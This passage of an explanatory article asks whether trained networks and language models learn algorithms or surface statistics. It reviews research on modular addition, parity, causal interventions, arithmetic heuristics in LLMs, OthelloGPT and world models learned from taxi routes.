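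These coincidences help because strengthening the link between 5 and a label reduces the loss on every pair that begins with 5 and has that label. The network can do this before it has learned anything about how two numbers combine, so its fastest early progress comes from frequencies involving a single number, much as the critics suggest. The correct sums have no such frequencies, so progress on them depends on the slower growth of the waves.

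### A prediction for XOR

The method would be of limited interest if it only recovered waves that researchers already knew about, so Wang and colleagues also applied it to bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. The XOR of two numbers, each written with six binary digits, has a 1 in every position where their digits differ and a 0 everywhere else. For example, 5 is 000101 and 3 is 000011, so their XOR is 000110, or 6.

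The matrices for XOR also share a set of eigenvectors. Each one assigns +1 to numbers with an even number of 1s in certain binary positions and −1 to the rest, unlike the waves of a 64-hour clock. For the second and third positions from the right, 5 (101) and 3 (011) both get −1, and 6 (110) gets +1. The sign for 6, which is 5 XOR 3, is the product of the signs for 5 and 3, and the same rule holds for every pair of numbers and every choice of positions. Units trained on XOR should therefore come to respond most strongly to individual patterns of this kind.

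In the trained network, units with one dominant pattern appeared and grew, and the three lists of weights in such a unit tended to share that pattern. This supports the claim that the training table determines the form of the solution. But XOR is closely related to modular addition, since it amounts to six separate additions on a two-hour clock. The calculation should also work for multiplication on a clock with a prime number of hours, if zero is left out, where it gives waves over the relabelled numbers.

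The method does not work for every table, because matrices can share a full set of eigenvectors only if the order of applying them makes no difference. Shifts meet this condition, since moving a list by two places and then three gives the same result as three and then two. The matrices for a table of random answers generally don't, and neither do those for a table of combined card shuffles. For such tasks, the method cannot separate the early updates into independent equations, even if a network can learn the task.

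### Parity on strings of any length

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) gives a second example of predicting a procedure from the data. Van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks to report whether a string contained an even or odd number of 1s. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time. It combines each symbol with a list of numbers called the hidden state to produce the next hidden state, using the same weights every time.

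Van Rossem and Saxe trained their main network, which had 100 units, on all 2,046 strings of one to ten binary digits. It then gave correct answers for far longer strings, up to 10,000 digits, the longest they tested. The training loss did not require this, because a network that got every string of eleven or more digits wrong would have had the same loss.

This does not contradict the theorems about hidden parities, in which gradient descent has no correlation to follow. Here the label depends on every digit, so there is no hidden set to find. The training data also include the strings "0" and "1", whose labels depend on a single digit.

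A finite automaton solves the task with two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. To find out whether the network had become such an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe recorded its hidden state after each training string at many points in training. They counted almost identical hidden states as one.

At first there were few distinct states, because the initial weights were small. The states then multiplied until they formed a complete tree, with a separate branch for every training string, and the network resembled a lookup table. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once every symbol led from one existing state to another, the tree had become a finite automaton, and the error fell for all the longer strings at the same moment. The automaton still had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm for removing duplicates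 reduced it to exactly the even–odd machine.

### Why the states merge

The strings 11 and 101 both contain two 1s, so the correct answer is the same for both, whatever follows them. If the network gives the right answer for 11 but the wrong one for 101, moving the hidden state for 101 towards the one for 11 also moves the answer for 101 towards the right one, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. Merging two states can therefore be the quickest way to reduce the loss. For 1 and 11, which need different answers, moving the states together would make at least one answer worse.

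From a simplified model of two nearby states, van Rossem and Saxe derived two conditions for a merger. The two strings must have the same correct answer after every continuation in the training data, and

C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation, which is 0 in this experiment. G measures how much the initial weights shrink the distance between two hidden states at each step, and is less than 1. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. Mergers therefore require enough data and small enough initial weights, and they are easier for longer strings, other things being equal.

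The experiments agreed with this. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, the two states had the same correct answers for every continuation. Mergers began only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, all the networks fitted their training strings, but their accuracy on strings of 100 digits was either 50 per cent, no better than guessing, or 100 per cent, with a sharp boundary between the two outcomes.

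The main network used no weight decay or other regularisation. So gradient descent does not always need regularisation to replace a table with an algorithm, although the clock networks needed it to generalise. In the recurrent network, the loss itself favoured the merger once the data and the initial weights were suitable.

The same pattern appeared with tasks defined by randomly generated automata of up to seven states. It was much less clear in a transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96. The transformer's attention patterns first became more varied and then merged, but its hidden states did not, and the number of states found depended heavily on how close two states had to be to be treated as one. Van Rossem and Saxe also cite work in which transformers failed to generalize parity to strings of arbitrary length.

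### Does training carry out an algorithm?

In both cases, the critics' description of training as averaging over examples helps explain the algorithm. For clock addition, the averaged updates contain the shift that each number causes. For running parity, they push the network to treat two strings alike if the same answers follow both. Gradient descent strengthens weights that fit these regularities, and the resulting network adds angles or keeps track of a state. Averaged updates do not guarantee such a result, though, since the recurrent networks with large initial weights were also trained with them and failed on long strings.

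These results are the best evidence so far for the stronger reply to the critics, that a task's structure can determine which procedure the model learns. In each case, the structure can be calculated from the data before training, by finding shared eigenvectors or by sorting strings by the answers that follow them.

The parity experiment comes closer than clock addition to supporting the boldest reply, that the sequence of updates itself executes an algorithm. A programmer could build the same automaton by writing out the tree of training strings and merging branches whose continuations have the same answers. The recurrent network went through recognisable versions of both stages during training, and did so again when the researchers changed the task. It started from ordinary random weights, whereas Abbe and Sandon put the algorithm into the initial weights of their construction.

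The match is loose, however. The network left many equivalent branches unmerged, including some whose strings were long enough, whereas a program would merge them all. The theory also doesn't specify the order of the mergers. It describes pairs of states that are already close together and leaves out the effects of the rest of the network. "Merging equivalent states" is a good summary of what training did, but van Rossem and Saxe do not show that each update corresponds to a definite step of such a program.

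### From clocks to language

These derivations depend on simple networks and unusually complete data. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training, and most of the theorems of He and colleagues assume that each unit starts with a single frequency. The recurrent network's training data included every string up to the maximum length. No comparable derivation yet predicts the algorithm a large language model learns for a task.

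The closest result for language comes from *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026), which also keeps only the leading term of the gradient early in training, but for an attention-based model trained on natural text. This gives an explicit formula for each set of weights. The weights of a trained transformer closely matched the formulas, even beyond the early stage, and the predicted features correlated with the behaviour of a real-world language model. But the formulas describe how the model learns which words are associated in meaning. A critic could fairly call this statistics in the running model, and it is very different from a procedure for adding numbers.

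Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the exact rule for updating a network and can record every weight and gradient. The learned algorithm is still hard to predict because the parts interact in complicated ways and real data have no simple description. A few shift matrices completely describe the data for a clock, but nobody has anything similar for a large collection of text. Simon and colleagues still expect a scientific theory of training to emerge, mainly one that predicts broad averages such as how performance changes with scale. Such a theory could predict how quickly a language model's error falls without predicting whether the model learns to add.

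## Arithmetic inside large language models, tested by intervention

Without such a theory, researchers who want to know how a language model adds have to examine trained models. The models are far too large for anyone to write out the whole calculation, so researchers propose a procedure that a model might use, change values inside the running network, and check whether its answer changes as it would if the model used that procedure. They disagree about how much these interventions prove.

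### Reading a value and swapping it

A network's activations are the numbers its inner units produce for a particular input. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a quantity from these activations. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

Suppose a network computes (a + b) + c, and two of its units copy a and b. A probe that adds these two activations recovers a + b perfectly even if the network never computes that sum, because the probe does the addition itself.

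To find out whether a network uses a value, researchers can swap it between two inputs. Let the first input be (1 + 2) + 3, with the answer 6, and the second (5 + 4) + 2, with the answer 11. A researcher runs the network on both, copies the activations that might hold a + b from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The new answer depends on what those activations hold:

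| What the copied activations hold | What the network then computes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | (1 + 2) + 3 | 6 |
| a | (5 + 2) + 3 | 10 |
| **a + b** | **9 + 3** | **12** |
| b + c | 1 + 6 | 7 |
| The final sum | 11 | 11 |

If the network adds a and b first and keeps their sum in those activations, it must output 12, which is wrong for both inputs. One such result could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score how well an algorithm fits a network. By this standard, a network carries out an algorithm if each of the algorithm's intermediate values is stored somewhere in the network and swapping it always changes the output as the algorithm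 predicts.

A network can spread a value across several units. Suppose one unit holds (a + b) + c and another holds (a + b) − c. Their activations are 6 and 0 for the first input and 11 and 7 for the second. Copying only one unit's activation from the second input to the first would change both a + b and c. But half the sum of the activations is a + b, and half their difference is c. A researcher can convert the activations to these coordinates, change a + b from the first input's 3 to the second input's 9, and convert back, which gives activations of 12 and 6. In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, so distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find coordinates in which the swaps work.

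### When too many algorithms fit

Several algorithms can pass the test in the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check the possible explanations one by one. One network had two inner layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is addition modulo 2. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. A network could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, then combine the results, or it could do the same with "a without b" and "b without a".

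Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network. Swaps worked perfectly for both, and they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate values to groups of units. They also tried starting with the circuits, deleting parts of the network to find those that still computed XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, and on average each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways.

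When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' inner layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several logical functions at once, which suggests that a richer task rules out some explanations. Still, in a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They admit that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

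Researchers can sometimes settle the dispute about statistics without finding a unique explanation. For example, both ways of computing XOR are task algorithms, so a researcher who can't tell which one a network uses may still be able to rule out a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues found a more serious problem that also affects the distinction between a task algorithm and a lookup table.

They proved that if the conversion between activations and intermediate values can be as complicated as one likes, provided it can be undone, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, the main one being that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Like the probe that added a and b, a complicated enough conversion can do the computation itself. It can identify the input from the activations,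 work out what the chosen algorithm would answer after a swap, and supply activations that make the network give that answer.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines which of the two names is repeated, then answers with the other one. With a flexible conversion, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time in untrained language models with random weights.

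### Stricter tests

The usual remedy is to allow only linear conversions, such as the sums and differences in the example above. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the score for linear conversions roughly followed the model's ability during training and was close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer conversion scored nearly perfectly throughout, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear restriction therefore seems to make the test informative, but it relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks sometimes do not, and say they are inclined to trust the linear results but cannot formally justify doing so.

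Another remedy is to test the conversion on inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the flexible conversion on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is also a useful control. If the method finds an algorithm there too, finding one in a trained network does not show that the network learned it.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since a rival explanation could use an entirely different algorithm and need only one more unit. They suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states and give causal reasons for leaving components out. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations if each lets them predict and control the network's behaviour. This pragmatic standard is too weak to support a claim about what a network is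 really doing.

### Addition by many partial rules

Two studies that used interventions to examine addition in language models reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues conclude that language models combine many heuristics, rather than remembering whole sums or following a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion weights), none of which had received extra training in arithmetic.

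The researchers gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations. They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from another problem and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operation to the final position, where ordinary layers of units in the middle and later parts of the network produced the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced every other component's activations with their averages, the model retained 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. They used only problems the model had solved correctly, so the circuit explains its correct answers better than its mistakes.

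Within each of the later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation. Many of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One unit was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when both numbers were odd, or when one number fell in a certain range. No such unit can identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 alone, but several together can. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of answers that end in 8, and a third raises those of answers below 165. The number 158 is the only one whose score all three raise.

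Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important units to at least one type of heuristic. This is weak evidence by itself, because they chose the categories by eye and counted an overlap of 60 per cent as a match. Their experiments with switching units off are more convincing. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. They also used the numbers in each problem to predict which units should matter. Switching off those units damaged the answer much more than switching off the same number of important units that did not match the problem.

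The heuristics also help explain the model's mistakes. Problems it got wrong had slightly more matching units than problems it got right, but together those units supported the correct answer less. The model therefore had relevant rules but applied them too weakly or unreliably.

In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics formed gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. Switching off 25 matching units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. The clock-table networks, by contrast, memorised the table before they learned to add. However, the copy from step 23,000 was the earliest with good arithmetic, so the study doesn't show how the ability began.

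### Addition on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how models represent the numbers they add. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three use a version of the Clock, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network.

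On their account, a model represents each number by its position on a straight line and on four circles. Counting up by 2 completes one turn of the first circle, and the other three take 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call this arrangement a generalised helix. Each number's position takes nine values to describe, one for the line and two for each circle.

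The sum 36 + 59 shows what each circle contributes. On the circle of 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle of 10 separates these answers much better.

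If the circles have equal weight and each gives an answer the cosine of its angle from the right one, as in the clock network, the total scores are:

| Answer | Circle of 100 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
| 96 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.95 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 105 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.81 |
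| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles alone cannot distinguish 95 from 195, so the model needs the line as well.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations at that number's position with the helix values for the right number, then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The model's actual activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the activations vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the model may use additional structure.

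They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLP units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In some layers, keeping only the nine values of the helix for a + b preserved the model's answers better than keeping the 27 directions in which the activations vary most.

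The argument is weakest on the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for each of the two inputs and one for their sum, but could not isolate the operation that combines the first two into the third. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

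### The same units, described twice

Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain why one found heuristics and the other an algorithm. Their findings otherwise agree. In both, a few attention heads move the numbers to the end of the problem, and a small share of the ordinary units in later layers then produces the answer.

Many of the heuristics could also be waves with a threshold. Suppose a unit's input is a wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at 1 when the sum is 95, and the unit is active only when its input is above 0.9. The wave is 0.81 for 94 and 96, so the unit responds only to sums ending in 5. If the wave repeats every 100 instead, the unit responds to sums from 88 to 102. Nikankin and colleagues would classify the first unit as a last-digit heuristic and the second as a range heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe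 both as reading from a helix. The second unit would also respond to sums from 188 to 202 unless the linear part of the helix contributed to its input.

In 2025, Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traced the model's calculations by linking features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, into circuits. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another determined its last digit. On the second path, a feature that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 raised the scores of all answers ending in 5. The researchers compare such features to entries in a lookup table, but the table contains sums of digits, so the same entry also works for 16 + 29 and 86 + 49.

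The three accounts are therefore largely compatible descriptions at different levels of detail. They differ on whether the model first forms a single representation of the sum and then produces the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and think findings about waves give only a partial view. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that there is a single representation, but they haven't identified the step that builds it, so a collection of partial rules could still build it.

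A more direct test would be to replace part of GPT-J's representation of the sum while it works out 36 + 59. A researcher could substitute the circles of 2, 5 and 10 from a problem whose answer is 42, and leave the circle of 100 and the line alone. The three replaced circles determine the last digit, so the answer should change from 95 to 92. If the model has no single representation of the sum, the answer should often be something other than 92.

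How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. In all these models, a number such as 59 is one token. Gemma-2-9B uses a separate token for each digit, so it needs extra steps to combine them, and Nikankin and colleagues say that such models might use a different method. Column addition is a more natural route for them, because it works digit by digit and they receive the digits separately.

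### Counting characters to the end of a line

Language models sometimes have to do arithmetic to predict ordinary text. In many documents, no line exceeds a fixed width. Suppose the width is 80 characters, the current line has 74, and the next word has eight letters. Adding a space and the word would make the line 74 + 1 + 8 = 83 characters long, so the next token should be a line break. The frequencies of short runs of words help little, because the same words can appear anywhere in a line. The model also receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to learn how many characters each token contains.

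*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. The model adds up the lengths of the line's tokens and represents the total as a position on a curve. Individual features respond to particular parts of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Astral Codex Ten, whose comparison with evolution drew on this study, explains the curve's six dimensions as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, while a single dimension would not separate neighbouring counts precisely enough.

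Attention heads then transform the curve in a way that Gurnee and colleagues call twisting, which can help the model compare the count with the width. If the curve were a circle with 3 degrees per character, a count of 74 would be at 222 degrees and a width of 80 at 240. A head that turned every count by 18 degrees would make the two line up when exactly six characters remain. Heads that turn the counts by different amounts could detect other distances, and the model could then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

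This is a strong counterexample to the claim that a model trained to predict the next token can only be matching familiar sequences. Here the next token is a line break, and the model predicts it by counting. The same model could still rely on familiar sequences for most other tokens.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study of openly available models, found features that encode position in a similar way, each most active near one position. A model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often missed their role in counting, so they are a poor substitute for causal tests.

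### Which training documents matter

If a model looks up its answers, training documents that contain those answers should have a large effect on them. Ruis and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning* (2024) with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training.

Such a measure can distinguish the one-weight model from a lookup table. The model y = wx, trained on the points (1, 3) and (2, 8), ends with w = 3.8. Without the second point, it would end with w = 3, and its answer would change for every input except 0. Deleting an entry from a lookup table changes only the answer to that question. A training example that affects many different answers in a similar way is therefore a sign that the model has learned something more general than individual answers.

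Ruis and colleagues measured how 5 million documents sampled from the training data of two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, influenced the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones. For mathematical questions, a document often had a similar influence on all questions of the same type. The most influential documents for these questions usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but many showed how to solve such problems with a formula or computer code.

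This is evidence that the models don't look up answers to these mathematical questions, but do something closer to lookup for the factual ones. The same model can therefore fit the critics' description on one kind of question but not another. However, influence functions are approximations, and the sample of documents could have left out influential copies of some answers. The result also doesn't identify the procedure the models use. Documents about slopes might teach a model to calculate a slope or to write the kind of text in which people calculate one, and both would affect many answers in a similar way.

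### How partial rules can be exact

"Statistics or an algorithm?" is a poor question to ask about the models in these studies, because a rule that favours results from 150 to 180 is neither a frequency counted in text nor a step in column addition. The boundary between statistics and algorithms is also less sharp than the question implies, since heuristics can combine into an exact procedure.

Suppose one part of a model always finds the last digit of a sum, and another estimates the sum with an error of at most 4. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 leaves the numbers from 88 to 96, of which only 95 ends in 5. Any nine consecutive numbers contain each last digit at most once, so this method gives the right answer for every sum on which both parts work as described. That makes it a task algorithm, although it doesn't carry digits from one column to the next. If the estimate could be off by 6,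 the method would no longer be exact, because an estimate of 90 would leave the numbers from 84 to 96, which include both 85 and 95.

Whether a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm therefore depends on the accuracy of its parts and the range of inputs. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums of two numbers below 100 wrong, so it has no exact method for that range. Llama3.1-8B gets only 2 per cent wrong. A lookup table of all 10,000 sums could match either score, but it would not explain why switching off a few units harms a whole class of related problems, or why the activations for a number can be replaced by nine values on a helix with little loss.

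## Behaviour on cases the training data did not cover

Researchers can also test how a model works without looking inside it, by giving it inputs unlike any in its training data. A model that weighs remembered cases should fail on these inputs, whereas a model that carries out the steps of the task should still get the right answer. To run the test, researchers only need to know what the training data contained and score the model's answers.

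### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input

How much the test shows depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. On the seven-hour clock, the similarity rule that averages the four neighbouring answers fails only when the correct answer is 0 or 6, so it gets 35 of the 49 pairs right if all the neighbouring answers are available. It would get every pair right on a test with no answers of 0 or 6, even if all the pairs were new.

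Hidden pairs like these are new inputs of a familiar kind, because each number appeared in training and only the combination is new. A new kind of input differs from all the training data in some way that matters to the task, such as its length. The recurrent networks that learned parity generalised to a new kind of input, since they trained on strings of up to ten digits and then correctly classified strings of 10,000 digits.

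It is hard to know which kinds of input are missing from text collected from the internet, so researchers often train models on data they control. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment in which models learned only from text where the verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right form of the verb when many words separated the two. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun would fit the training text equally well, but it would produce "The keys to the cabinet is" instead of "The keys to the cabinet are".

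### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, but a written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it neither the rules nor the layout of the board. In games outside the training data, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

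Othello has four possible opening moves. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another model without the games that began with one particular move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so a stored list of games cannot explain the result. But different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training data may still have contained many of the test positions.

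Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the model's activations. The best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

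"Emergent World Representations" repeats the experiment with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the model could not have seen them in training. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore did not need to have seen a whole board to find its legal moves. However, an impossible board can still consist of ordinary lines of discs, so a model with separate rules for small parts of the board could also pass this test.

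Later work found many such rules in this model. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, describes one that applies when a player takes square A4 while B4 and C4 are already occupied. It shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards showing them as held by the player who has just moved. The rule sometimes applies by mistake, and later layers then correct the record.

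Lin and colleagues also studied how the model computes moves from its representation of the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a move to a particular square legal. For 75 per cent of these patterns, they found units in the middle and later layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. They concluded that the model probably relies on a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

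As with addition in language models, the model's method here may combine heuristics with a task algorithm. A program given the board could find every legal move by checking all 1,036 patterns. The model's method is approximate in how it works out the board. A person can update the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer has only eight steps to process a game of up to 60 moves. In a comment on the post, one reader doubted that a transformer of this size could use a much more systematic method.

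Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report a weakness that the earlier error rate did not capture. They added up the probability the model gave to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1 per cent at move 58. Boards late in a game depend on more moves, so a method that tracks them with approximate rules has more chances to go wrong.

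### Street maps and forced detours

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it keeps track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

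The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each transformer received the start and destination of a ride and predicted the turns one at a time, as compass directions. Some models learned from the shortest routes, and others from random walks to the destination. On pairs of start and destination that were absent from the training data, between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

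The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The share of valid routes changed as follows:

| Probability of a detour at each step | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
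| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route training data had about 40 tokens per ride. At that length, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step gives about a third of rides at least one detour, which is close to the share that the detours made fail. A single unexpected turn was therefore usually enough to make the shortest-route model fail.

Critics would expect this failure from a model that weighs remembered cases. Detours are a new kind of input for the shortest-route model, because its training rides never left the best route. They are much more like the random-walk model's training data, so that model's better result is weaker evidence of a general method. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. When they replaced some of each model's moves with other legal ones, the model trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on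 championship games failed immediately.

The random-walk model also had problems. When each forced turn was the legal one to which it assigned the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell to 51 per cent at the highest detour rate. The researchers also compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model that tracks its location correctly should allow the same continuations after both routes, but this one did so only about half the time. A map reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was far from having recovered the street map.

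### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internals and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also found evidence that the model represents which intersection each turn leads to.

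To test whether the model uses its encoded position, the researchers changed it. They chose two intersections, each one turn from the destination but in a different direction, and changed the model's activations to encode the second instead of the first. The model's next turn was then correct for the second intersection in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they substituted random intersections and zero without an edit. When they removed a separate signal that encoded the direction of the destination, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

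One proposed explanation for the model's failures is interference between its representations of intersections. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in its activations, but about 244 dimensions account for most of the variation among them, so the directions overlap. On unfamiliar rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it. The model then picks a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one.

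Many such mistakes are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. The model can also correct its position using the previous few intersections. The serious failures mostly happen late in rides that are still far from their destination. In the model's usual rides, only 0.1 per cent of positions came after at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 moves from the destination. In a test with randomly chosen destinations, this figure rose to 5.4 per cent. Detours that forced the model to take the least likely turn had a similar effect, because that turn usually led away from the destination.

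This also explains at least some of the failures with pairs of routes. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs that led to the same place. The model located itself correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including 94 that had failed the test. In those 94, it went wrong later, while following the continuations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the model's success rate with forced detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The remaining failures suggest either that interference at this point in the network is only part of the problem or that the correction was imperfect.

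The random-walk model's failure on unfamiliar rides therefore did not mean that it lacked a usable map. By contrast, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and that model never reached the destination in the detour test. Both models learned by gradient descent to predict the next turn, but they were trained on different rides and differed in size.

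Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used a narrower network and trained it on random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They also added a second objective, predicting the network's own next inner state. When Beckmann and colleagues tested networks of this shape on forced detours, the success rate was 78.5 per cent with the extra objective and 77.5 per cent without it. Most of the improvement over 63 per cent must therefore have another cause, such as the network's shape or longer training. The extra objective did make the streets easier to read from the activations.

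*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models handled detours better when trained to predict several tokens at once. But the detours occurred with a probability of only 1 per cent, and at that rate the original random-walk model already produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time.

### Planetary orbits without a law of gravity

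A new task can also test what a model has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside the training data.

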